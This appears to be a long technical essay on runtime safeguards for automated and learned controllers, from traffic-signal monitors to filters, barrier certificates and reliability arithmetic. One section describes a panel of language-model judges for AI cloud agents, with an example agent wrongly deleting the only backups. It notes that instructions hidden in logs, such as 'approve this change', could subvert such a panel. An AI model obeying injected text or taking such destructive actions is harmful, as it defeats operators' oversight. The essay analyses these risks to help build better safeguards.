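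In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) generated a shield for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads are never green at the same time, both turn red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red between one road's green and the other's. The software took a fraction of a second to produce a circuit with 5 memory cells and 41 logic gates. They tested the shield with a controller in which they had planted a subtle bug that made it switch straight from one green to the other if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment.

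Unlike a signal monitor, a shield keeps the intersection in normal service when the controller requests conflicting greens. The intersection would still need a monitor to catch faults in the switches and wiring, because the shield checks only commands.

Shields can also be designed for goals that can be partly met. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of a citywide traffic signal controller with a local shield at one junction, designed to limit both uneven queues and its own interference. Such a shield could give a neglected side street a green light, but because it trades one aim off against the other, it wouldn't guarantee a maximum wait.

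### Tests of shields and filters

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) added shields to the training of learned controllers. One example is a 100-litre tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The tank can fill at up to 2 litres a second, so the shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

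Newer experiments use much larger learned controllers. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter on robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter looks ahead with an exact simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. It increased the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third were still unsafe. The filter also made a few safe episodes unsafe, at most seven in any combination.

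A filter's design affects how much useful work the robot still does. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) adds a filter to policies only after they have learned from human demonstrations. The filter slows the robot when a person is near but keeps it on its planned path. On a real robot, the policies succeeded about 80% of the time with or without the filter. The unfiltered policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time and broke a constraint in every run, while the filtered policies never broke one.

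In simulation, task success was 51% higher with this filter than with a barrier function. A likely reason is that a barrier filter pushes the robot sideways into positions the demonstrations never covered, where the policy performs badly.

### Learned barrier functions

For many machines, nobody can write down a good barrier function, so researchers train a neural network to act as one. If the network meets the mathematical conditions for a barrier function in every state, it is a certificate, or proof, that the system is safe, but checking every state is difficult.

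*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* reports how long an offline checker took to verify neural networks for a simulated satellite approaching another. The checker took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It had not finished after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

The alternative is to check the certificate during operation, and only in the region the satellite could soon reach. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds. For the network that the offline checker couldn't finish checking, the monitor found a fault in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

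Such a warning means that the proof fails somewhere nearby, but the satellite may not be in danger. Near the edge of the safe region, the warning may come too late for a backup to help. The reported check times are averages, but an interlock's designer needs to know the longest time a check can take.

### Does the policy come to lean on its filter?

A filter can hide a policy's mistakes during training. In the tank at 9.0 metres, the filter changes requests for 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.7, so they all lead to the same reward and training does not discourage any of them. The filter also keeps the system away from dangerous states, so the policy is not trained in them.

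Gadipudi and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with three robots and four obstacles. After they trained a policy behind a barrier filter and removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. When the policy learned only from the corrected actions, this fell to 8.0%. When the researchers also taught it what the filter would do in thousands of artificial near-collisions, the collisions stopped.

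Across all settings, policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes run without a filter. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, this is consistent with a true rate as high as one in 600. When the team grew from 3 robots to 16 without retraining, a policy with the extra lessons collided in 7% of episodes, while the policies without them collided in every episode.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters if a learned controller comes to depend on the safeguard it trained with. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that training with a safeguard always risks creating this dependence. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes the dependence as harmless as long as the safeguard stays on when the controller is in use.

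*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supports the second view with a proof. If a policy trains and operates behind the same ideal filter, it can perform as well as the best policy that is safe by itself. An ideal filter blocks an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe.

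The experiments used two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five training runs per task. One filter simulated each action followed by a stop and allowed no violations during training. The other relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter. Final performance with either filter matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

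Training a policy without the filter can also cause problems. In *FAITH* (2026), which tests a learned filter, policies scored worse and were slightly less safe when their training ignored the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid needless corrections.

The evidence therefore favours training with the filter if it will stay in place, but performance is only part of the case for an interlock. If a policy collides in 98% of episodes without its filter, almost any failure of the filter causes an accident, whereas a policy that rarely needs correction would usually get through the same failure unharmed. Designers can train with the filter and still get a policy that rarely needs it by penalizing corrected commands, as Phan and colleagues did with their pendulum, and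 by testing the policy without its filter in a simulator.

The intervention rate is another useful measure. In one pendulum test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safeguard intervened on 80.6% of steps, so it did most of the controlling.

### How much code has to be trusted?

An independent device should be small enough to check completely. Hobbs and colleagues add that aircraft and spacecraft often have limited computing power, because their computers must be light and withstand vibration or radiation. The methods in this section differ greatly in what they would require of such a device.

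| Method | Example | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Tank with one pump | One formula and its constants |
| Lookup table | Signal at the railway | 30 entries, the rules and the train model |
| Optimiser | Team of 20 robots | The solver, its running time and every constraint |
| Learned barrier function | Satellite with the smallest network | About 140 weights and a proof about them |

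The tank filter needs one multiplication, a little addition and one comparison. If the level and the request each have 1,024 possible values, a tester checking 1,000 combinations a second can try all of them, about a million, in under 20 minutes.

A lookup table is just as simple to run, and users don't have to trust the software that solved the game, because a separate program can check that the table forbids every dangerous state and that each permitted command leads to a state with at least one permitted command. But tables grow quickly with the number of measurements, and six measurements with 100 values each would need a trillion entries.

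An optimiser can handle such systems without a table, but it is a much larger program and its running time can vary. In Gadipudi and colleagues' work, the typical calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for a team of 3 robots and 16.9 milliseconds for a team of 20, because the number of pairs to keep apart rises from 3 to 190.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) lists predictable computation among the requirements for industrial filters. It reduces the filter to a single quadratic program with one tuning parameter. A learned approximation can speed up the filter, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. For some linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues replace the optimiser with a formula that caps the command, which brings the filter close to a comparator.

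The optimiser can also run on an ordinary computer outside the trusted device. Finding the nearest safe command is difficult, but checking a proposed one takes only a few multiplications and a comparison for each constraint. A small separate device could do this check and switch to a fixed safe action if the check failed or no command arrived in time. For the tank, that action is turning off the pump, but for a team of drones the device would need a trusted backup controller instead.

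## What if simple sensors cannot measure the danger?

A signal monitor and a tank filter can apply their rules directly to measured voltages and water levels. A camera image is harder to use. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera. Each frame contains 216,000 values, none of which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A neural network of about 100 layers estimates that distance, and a conventional controller steers by the estimate. If the network estimates 0.2 metres when the true distance is 4 metres, a monitor that only checks whether the estimate is within limits will accept it.

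Changes to computer systems raise the same problem. A routine command that deletes old backups may differ by a single folder name from a disastrous one that deletes the only backup. A monitor has to interpret what the commands mean to tell them apart.

Designers can look for an independent physical measurement, try to detect inputs unlike the training data, or use one or more other learned models to check the decision.

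### Other ways to measure position on a taxiway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a safeguard for a taxiing network of this kind. Collins Aerospace and its partners demonstrated it on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. The safeguard had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without unnecessary stops.

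Three monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one adds up GPS velocity readings. A vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection, and takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate. An inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings when neither of the others is available.

These estimates go wrong in different ways. A constant error of 5 centimetres per second in the sideways velocity puts the GPS estimate 3 metres out after a minute. A constant error of 1 centimetre per second squared in the acceleration puts the inertial estimate 18 metres out over the same time. Errors in the vision monitor don't build up this way, so the system uses it to correct the GPS position. But the monitor needs a visible line, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists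 obscured centreline markings among the possible causes of an aircraft leaving the side of a runway.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that the components meet those specifications. The proof covers how the monitor and command are chosen, but not whether the position estimates are accurate.

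The command depends on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose it is taxiing at 25 knots, about 13 metres a second, and heading 5 degrees away from the line. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it would travel 41 metres and drift 3.6 metres sideways before stopping. At half the speed, it would drift only 0.9 metres. SLOW therefore makes a later HALT safer. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

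To test the safeguard, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at 16:00 with and without the safeguard. In the run with the safeguard, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They also intervened when a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon.

GPS works the same way in any light, so the safeguard could detect that the aircraft was drifting off course without recognising that afternoon images were the problem. This is the main advantage of an independent measurement. The evidence is still thin, because Cofer presents only a few demonstrations of a defect the team had planted and gives no rates for missed dangers or unnecessary stops.

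Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network they guard. On a taxiway they probably can, since a monitor only has to establish that the aircraft is within a few metres of the line, while good steering needs more precision. But GPS can't detect a person on the taxiway. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, which makes an independent check difficult.

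### Checking an image against a known shape

Sometimes the monitor can use a fact about the world instead of a second sensor. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. A network marks points such as the runway's corners in a camera image, and a separate calculation gives the aircraft's position and orientation.

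Four corners give eight image coordinates, while position and orientation together have only six unknowns, so two values are left over for a consistency check. The software finds the position that best fits the corners the network marked, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and rejects the image if they are too far from the marks. GPS receivers use a similar method to find a faulty satellite signal when they have more signals than they need.

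The check can miss an error that moves all the corners together, as if the aircraft were somewhere else, because the corners still form a possible view of the runway. It also divides each mismatch by the network's uncertainty estimate for that corner, so a bad fit can pass if those estimates are too high. The monitor therefore relies partly on information from the component it is checking.

Valentin and colleagues added the geometric check because a network can produce badly wrong outputs with very high confidence on unfamiliar images.

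### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Dario and colleagues distinguish three things a monitor of a learned component can look for: conditions the system was not designed for, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs the model will get wrong.

Operating conditions are often the easiest thing to check. If someone had written a rule limiting the network trained on morning data in the Collins test to mornings, a clock would have been enough to catch its use at other times. But engineers often use machine learning because they can't list all the relevant conditions.

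An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. One common design records the network's internal response to each training image, measures how far the response to a new image is from the recorded ones, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Another design trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the training images, and treats a poor reconstruction of a new image as a sign that it is unfamiliar.

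However, a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness.

A perfect detector given 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones would flag every brightened image. Of those 1,000 alarms, 804 would be for images the network classified correctly. The detector would also raise no alarm for 63 original images that the network misclassified. It would therefore get a perfect score for spotting unfamiliar images but miss almost a quarter of the network's 259 mistakes. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should score monitors by the errors they catch.

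The choice of test can also make a detector look better than it is. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a signal for detecting unfamiliar situations. A small pilot suggested a gain ten times as large as the one in the stricter main evaluation, where the gain on the same measure was not significant.

Limiting false alarms makes detection even harder. *RAPT* (2026), which proposes a detector for humanoid robots, allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of simulated episodes. Several older detectors separated normal from abnormal episodes well overall but lost much of their sensitivity at this limit. The new detector's detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the best of these older detectors.

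The system also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) designs the detector and the controller together. The controller tolerates perception errors up to a stated limit, and the detector predicts when the error will exceed it. The detector therefore has a specific condition to predict, but its prediction is still statistical.

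Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem in their pendulum and rover tests by monitoring physical quantities. They mention out-of-distribution detection only as possible future work, so their successful takeovers are not evidence that a monitor can recognise a misread image.

### When danger is rare

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if danger is rare enough. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous decisions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A million decisions would give these results:

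| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The monitor raises 10,094 alarms, of which only 95 are correct, or about one in 106. It misses five dangerous decisions. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 safe decisions.

Whether the monitor's error rates are tolerable depends on how often the system makes decisions. At 200 decisions a day, the monitor raises about two alarms a day and misses a dangerous decision every 2.7 years. At one decision a second, it raises over 870 alarms a day and misses a dangerous decision every 2.3 days.

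The effect of these alarms also depends on what each one triggers. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, checking the alarms from a million decisions takes about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for each danger found. If each alarm stops an aircraft or switches an intersection's signals to flashing, the roughly 10,000 false alarms could cause more harm than the 95 correct ones prevent.

A second monitor can reduce either kind of error. This table assumes two equally accurate monitors whose errors are independent.

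| Rule for blocking a decision | Dangerous decisions passed per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 5 | 9,999 |
| Either of two monitors objects | 0.25 | 19,898 |
| Both monitors object | 9.75 | 100 |

Real monitors often miss the same dangers, so the benefit is usually smaller. The figures also assume that the controller doesn't keep retrying after a rejection.

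### A panel of judges for cloud changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a panel of learned judges for AI agents that manage cloud systems. In one example, an agent has to free up disk space and finds a folder named "active". The agent assumes from the name that the folder holds backups in progress and decides to delete the contents, which are the database's only usable restore points. The command is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access controls let it through.

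Under the proposal, the agent can't make the change itself. It submits a description of the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of the evidence it used. Software then scores the possible consequences. The score depends on the most serious aspect of the change, so a small but irreversible deletion can score as high as a change to many machines. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score.

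The judges are language models from different families with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each runs in isolation, can read the relevant system data but not change anything, and signs its vote. In the test, low-risk changes went to two judges, medium-risk ones to four and high-risk ones to seven. Riskier changes also need stronger approval, and judges in certain critical roles can veto a change.

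A separate gate carries out the change only if the right judges voted, their signatures are valid, the votes refer to this exact change, and the system's recorded state hasn't changed since the vote. These are fixed checks, like a signal monitor's comparison with its table. If every change has to go through the gate and the gate's keys stay secret, it guarantees that no agent can skip the vote, though whether the judges are right remains a matter of probability.

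He and Yu built a prototype and wrote 500 artificial scenarios based on templates, some of them drawn from public incidents. They used 100 to calibrate the system and the rest to test it. The main results exclude scenarios with no clear answer.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
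| Several judges using the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Adding judges that used the same model didn't help. The judges' roles also mattered, since they approved 14.8% of unsafe changes when they all had generic instructions. In a simulation where the mixed panel's errors were completely correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%.

The 0.3% error rate is about two mistakes in 600 trials (120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times). This is a large improvement over the other methods, but the scenarios may not resemble the changes a real company's agents would propose. The excluded cases may also be the ones where good judgement matters most.

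About a third of the test trials were unsafe, so 94% of the panel's rejections were correct. If only one real change in 10,000 were dangerous, about one rejection in 312 would be correct at the same error rates. Out of every million changes, the panel would let through 0.3 dangerous ones, compared with 18.5 when a model reviews its own work, but it would also block about 31,000 safe ones. According to He and Yu, people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly, so sending every rejection to a person could undo some of the benefit.

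Unlike a voltage monitor, a panel of language models is vulnerable to instructions, such as "approve this change", that an attacker hides in a log file the panel reads. Isolation, strict data formats and different model families reduce this risk, but He and Yu acknowledge that these measures don't remove it.

### Rechecking decisions in a telecom network

A decision can also become dangerous after a monitor has correctly approved it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) addresses this problem in mobile networks, where several AI controllers may manage the same equipment.

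In one example, traffic is low and an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels serving an area. The decision is safe at that point. Before it takes effect, a second controller forecasts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. Neither controller has made an error, but carrying out the first decision could now leave users without service.

The proposed assurance layer stores each action with the assumptions behind it, such as "traffic is below this threshold" and "no other controller needs this carrier". It rechecks these assumptions before the action takes effect. In the example, the layer lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. It can also accept, delay or reject an action, or reverse one already carried out. When controllers conflict, the one with the higher priority normally prevails, so a controller that protects service could override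 one that saves energy.

A fixed check can compare traffic with a threshold without using a learned model. It is harder to list every assumption behind the decisions of a controller whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Belter and Głąbowski would compile this list from operators' rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, explanations of which inputs influenced it, and experience of past decisions. The last two sources are statistical, and the list may still be incomplete. When information is missing, the layer can treat a decision as valid only while conditions stay the same.

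The check must also be fast. Some control loops in the Open Radio Access Network, an architecture for mobile networks, allow between 10 milliseconds and 1 second for the decision, the check and the action together. He and Yu's panel would be too slow for these loops, since it took a median of 1.45 seconds even for low-risk changes. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running simple checks before each action and deeper analysis in the background. They propose a way to define a valid decision, but they haven't built or measured the system, so there is no evidence of how many dangerous decisions it would catch.

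### Is a statistical monitor worth having?

A statistical monitor can prevent accidents without being perfect. In the base-rate example, it cuts the dangerous decisions that pass from 100 to 5 per million, and a monitor that missed 20% would still block most of them. A monitor's task is also easier than the controller's, because it only has to accept or reject each decision and can reject uncertain ones. For dangers that depend on meaning, the alternative may be fixed rules that miss a third of the cases, as in He and Yu's test.

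Some of its errors can also have proven limits. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode, whenever the episode ends. This is much more useful than a limit on each check, because a monitor that runs 50 times a second with a 1% false-alarm rate per check would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

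Critics object that a learned monitor only moves the verification problem. The designer couldn't prove that the controller was safe, and now has to establish how often a second learned system misses danger. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of dangerous decisions, a tester needs 59 independent dangerous cases with no misses. Showing a miss rate below 0.3% takes about 1,000 such cases. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, finding 1,000 in real operation means examining about 10 million decisions.

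Testers can invent dangerous cases instead, but the results apply only to the kinds of danger they thought of. The monitor may do worse on unfamiliar dangers, which are a major reason for having it. Testers must also retest the monitor whenever its model is updated.

The critics are right that a statistical monitor can't support the kind of safety claim that a signal monitor can, but it can still be useful if its authority is limited. The Collins design limits it well. The position monitors trigger interventions, and the detector for unfamiliar images only helps determine when the aircraft may return to normal after a SLOW or HALT. A false alarm from the detector keeps the aircraft slowed or stopped for longer. If the detector misses an unfamiliar image, the network resumes steering, but the position monitors can still stop the aircraft.

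Cloud systems can use a similar division. Zheng and colleagues recommend independent checks on a learned model's output wherever engineers can specify what counts as correct. For example, a simple program can enforce the rule "at least one usable backup must remain" whatever the judges decide. He and Yu's change requests can include such conditions, but the proposing agent writes the request, so the operator would need to set the most important ones separately.

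## How reliable and independent must the safeguard be?

A signal monitor avoids most of the statistical errors of a learned monitor, but it can still break. For instance, if the contacts of its output relay weld together, the monitor can detect a conflict but can't make the lights flash. The fault may go unnoticed until a conflict occurs or a technician tests the monitor.

At a monitored signal, crossing roads can both stay green only if the controller fails dangerously while the monitor is out of action. Frankenberger (2011), in *Re: First real-world SCADA attack in US*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, calls this being "two failures deep".

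### A monitor that breaks between tests

Some failures are easy to detect. A broken relay coil puts the intersection into flash, and the monitor's self-checks detect certain faults in its memory and processor. The dangerous failures stop the monitor from tripping and give no sign. Let λ be the rate of these dangerous failures and *T* the time between full tests, which engineers call proof tests.

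A failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, so on average the device stays broken for *T*/2 before a test reveals it. It is therefore out of action for about λ*T*/2 of the time. This is also the chance that it doesn't work when a demand arrives, a demand being an occasion on which it has to act to prevent harm. Engineers call this chance the probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

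PFD ≈ λ*T*/2.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator, uses this formula for devices that take little time to repair.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is one failure per million hours and a technician tests the monitor once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The PFD is then 0.0044, or about one in 230. If the timing computer commands conflicting greens once every ten years on average, the monitor faces 0.1 demands a year and fails to catch 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 of them a year. That averages one uncaught conflict about every 2,300 years at a single intersection, or one in less than five years across a city with 500 intersections.

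### When the controller makes more demands

Now suppose the city installs a learned controller that requests conflicting greens 50 times a year at each intersection. The monitor breaks once in 114 years on average, and if someone repairs it after the first uncaught conflict, each breakdown leads to only one. Each intersection would therefore average about one uncaught conflict in 114 years. Multiplying 50 by 0.0044 gives 0.22 a year, which is too high because it counts repeated conflicts during the same breakdown.

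The multiplication goes wrong because it assumes that a demand is unlikely to arrive while the monitor is broken. With 50 demands a year, one arrives about a week after the breakdown, long before the yearly test. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, a paper for the process industries, gives a formula that covers both cases:

*H* = λ(1 − e^(−*DT*/2)).

*H* is the rate of harm and *D* is the number of demands a year. The term in brackets approximates the chance that a demand arrives before the next test. When demands are rare, the formula reduces to *D* times the PFD. When they are frequent, the term in brackets approaches 1 and *H* approaches λ, which is 0.0088 a year in this example.

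| Demands a year | *D* × PFD | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00043 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0087 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.0088 |

With the same monitor, the learned controller makes 500 times as many demands as the old program and causes about 20 times as many uncaught conflicts.

The controller's quality still matters when there are more than a few demands a year. The rate of uncaught conflicts is capped at λ only if someone notices the first one. On a quiet road at night, conflicting greens may cause no crash and no complaint, so the monitor stays broken through later demands. The rate of conflicts can then climb well above λ.

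Screening a learned controller's requests before they reach the monitor also greatly reduces uncaught conflicts. A policy that requests conflicting greens once in every million phase changes places about 1.4 demands a year on the monitor at a busy intersection. By King's formula, a city with 500 such intersections would have about two uncaught conflicts a year. If software in front of the monitor rejects 99% of the bad requests, the city would have about one every 33 years.

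King is concerned about wasting money. In a case from the oil and gas industry, operators expected high pressure in a vessel to trigger a protective system about 22 times a year. Using the simple product, they would have needed a PFD of 0.0023. Under the correct formula, the system could fail dangerously once in 20 years, which a cheaper design could achieve. With learned controllers, the more serious mistake is probably using an interlock that is too unreliable. This can happen when an engineer chooses an interlock for a conventional controller that rarely fails and keeps it when a learned controller takes over.

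### Could more frequent tests make up for it?

With 50 demands a year, a technician would have to test the monitor every 17.5 hours to bring the rate of harm back down to 0.00044.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, found the same pattern in an example based on a gas flare. With 2 demands a year, the protective system needed 3.6 full tests a year, and with 20 demands it needed 36. With a safety target ten times stricter, 20 demands a year required 359 tests. They consider such schedules unrealistic and warn that the tests would wear out the equipment. They suggest giving some credit for successful responses to real demands, alongside regular tests.

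That credit should be small for a signal monitor. A trip on a conflict between northbound and eastbound traffic confirms that the relay and the flasher work, but it leaves 495 of the 496 entries in a 32-channel monitor's table untested.

Automatic tests have a similar weakness. In an HSE example, a valve fails dangerously 0.016 times a year and gets a full test every four years, so its PFD is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals some of the possible faults and cuts the PFD to 0.015. Doing this every hour would only bring it down to 0.014, because the other faults go undetected until the full test.

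A full test of a signal monitor needs a technician at the cabinet. Under the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012), the technician removes the switches that power the lamps, confirms that the monitor reports a missing red on every channel, and puts the switches back. For monitors with extra features, the technician applies mains voltage to an amber while the same movement has a green. Then the technician steps the controller through its displays and tests conflicts against a sheet written for that intersection. According to the procedure, the missing-red test won't work at some intersections because the red inputs of channels 5 and 6 have a permanent voltage on them. A monitor wired this way also can't detect a dark red signal on those channels in normal service.

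### One event that disables both

The arithmetic so far treats the controller's and monitor's failures as independent. Suppose instead that 1% of the old timing computer's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because lightning damages both. At 0.1 controller failures a year, these common-cause failures add 0.001 uncaught conflicts a year, more than twice the original 0.00044.

If *c* is the share of controller failures that also disable the safeguard, and demands are rare, the rate of harm is roughly

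*H* ≈ *D*(PFD + *c*).

A more reliable monitor helps little once *c* is the larger term. With *c* at 1%, a monitor that fails a tenth as often reduces the total from 0.00144 to 0.00104, or by about 28%.

A second monitor of the same type also helps less than expected, because some failures can disable both. If the two broke independently, the chance of finding both broken would be about (λ*T*)²/3, or 0.000026, 170 times lower than for one monitor. If 5% of their dangerous failures disable both at once, the chance is about 0.00024, only 18 times lower. King makes the same simplification for three voting pressure sensors, treating their shared failures as the dominant part of the risk.

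It is hard to measure *c*. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.44%, the PFD in the example, a city would need to observe about 680 controller failures, none of which also disabled the monitor. With 500 signals and one failure per signal every ten years, this would take almost 14 years. Engineers therefore have to look for shared parts in the design instead.

| Shared part | How one fault could defeat both devices |
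|---|---|
| Power | A surge damages both circuit boards |
| Sensors | A gauge reads low, so the controller overfills a tank and the safeguard allows it |
| Clock | A clock runs at double speed, so both devices measure a 1.5-second yellow as 3 seconds |
| Data link | Both devices receive the same outdated readings |
| Configuration tool | An engineer enters a wrong pair of movements once, and the tool copies it into the timing plan and the monitor's table |
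| Maintainer | A technician sets up both devices from an old drawing |
| Authors of the specifications | Nobody thinks of a pedestrian crossing, so neither device takes account of it |

Some of these are cheap to fix. A signal monitor's relay already trips when shared power is lost, and a separate clock costs very little. The last three rows are harder to fix because they involve people and paperwork, and two entirely separate computers in a cabinet can hold the same wrong information.

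The 1% figure may not apply to a learned controller. Most of the extra demands the controller places on the safeguard would come from bad decisions, which don't physically damage a monitor. But it may make its worst decisions in unusual conditions, such as a storm, which are also hard on sensors and power supplies. A safeguard that relied on the same cameras as the controller could have a high *c* in a storm even if its average *c* was low.

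A city can also start from the risk it will accept and work backwards. If it wants no more than one uncaught conflict in 20 years across 500 signals, the limit is 0.0001 uncaught conflicts per signal per year. At 0.1 demands a year, the sum of PFD and *c* must then not exceed 0.001. If the city splits this equally, it must test the monitor about every six weeks and ensure that no more than one controller failure in 2,000 also disables the monitor. At 1.4 demands a year, it would have to test every three days, and the limit on shared failures would be one in 28,000, so the only practical way to meet the target would be to reduce the demands.

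### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is the best-known case of a safeguard sharing almost everything with its controller. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that killed or seriously injured patients.

According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the Therac-25's two predecessors, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, used software mainly to make a hand-operated machine more convenient. On the Therac-25, software controlled everything. The manufacturer, AECL, removed many of the hardware interlocks and left most of the safety checks to the software. Sensors still measured the beam, but a program had to interpret their readings and act on them. A software fault could therefore cause an overdose and disable the protection against it.

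The Therac-20 is a rough comparison. Technocrawler's *The Therac-25 is a computerized device that delivers radiation treatment* (2012), a post on a personal blog, reports that the Therac-20's software had the same flaws as the Therac-25's, but that its hardware interlocks physically prevented overdoses. If this is right, the interlocks also made the software look safer than it was, because its errors hurt nobody. Anyone who judged the software by its accident record would have seen little reason to keep the interlocks. An operator can avoid this mistake by logging every interlock trip and using the number of trips to measure the controller's quality, since the accident record mostly reflects how well the interlock works.

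AECL's later corrections included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Like a signal monitor, it acts only after the dangerous event has begun, and ends it very quickly.

The Therac-25 accidents are strong evidence against moving safety checks into the controller's own software, but weaker evidence about software accidents in general. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors played a part. In most computer-related accidents, the program met its requirements, but the requirements were incomplete or wrong. A hardware interlock built to the same requirements would have the same flaw. Hardware backups have also become less separate from software since the accidents. Leveson observes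 in *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years later, that software often controls the backups still in use.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

If the controller and the safeguard both have to use software, one precaution is to have different people write the two programs. Engineers began trying a similar approach, called N-version programming, in the late 1970s. Several teams independently write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently.

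In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same one million random cases.

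Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the significance level they had chosen.

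In one pair, program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on 0.3 cases, but program 20 failed on all 323 cases where program 8 failed. If program 8 were a controller and program 20 its safeguard, the safeguard would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time overall but every time the controller was wrong.

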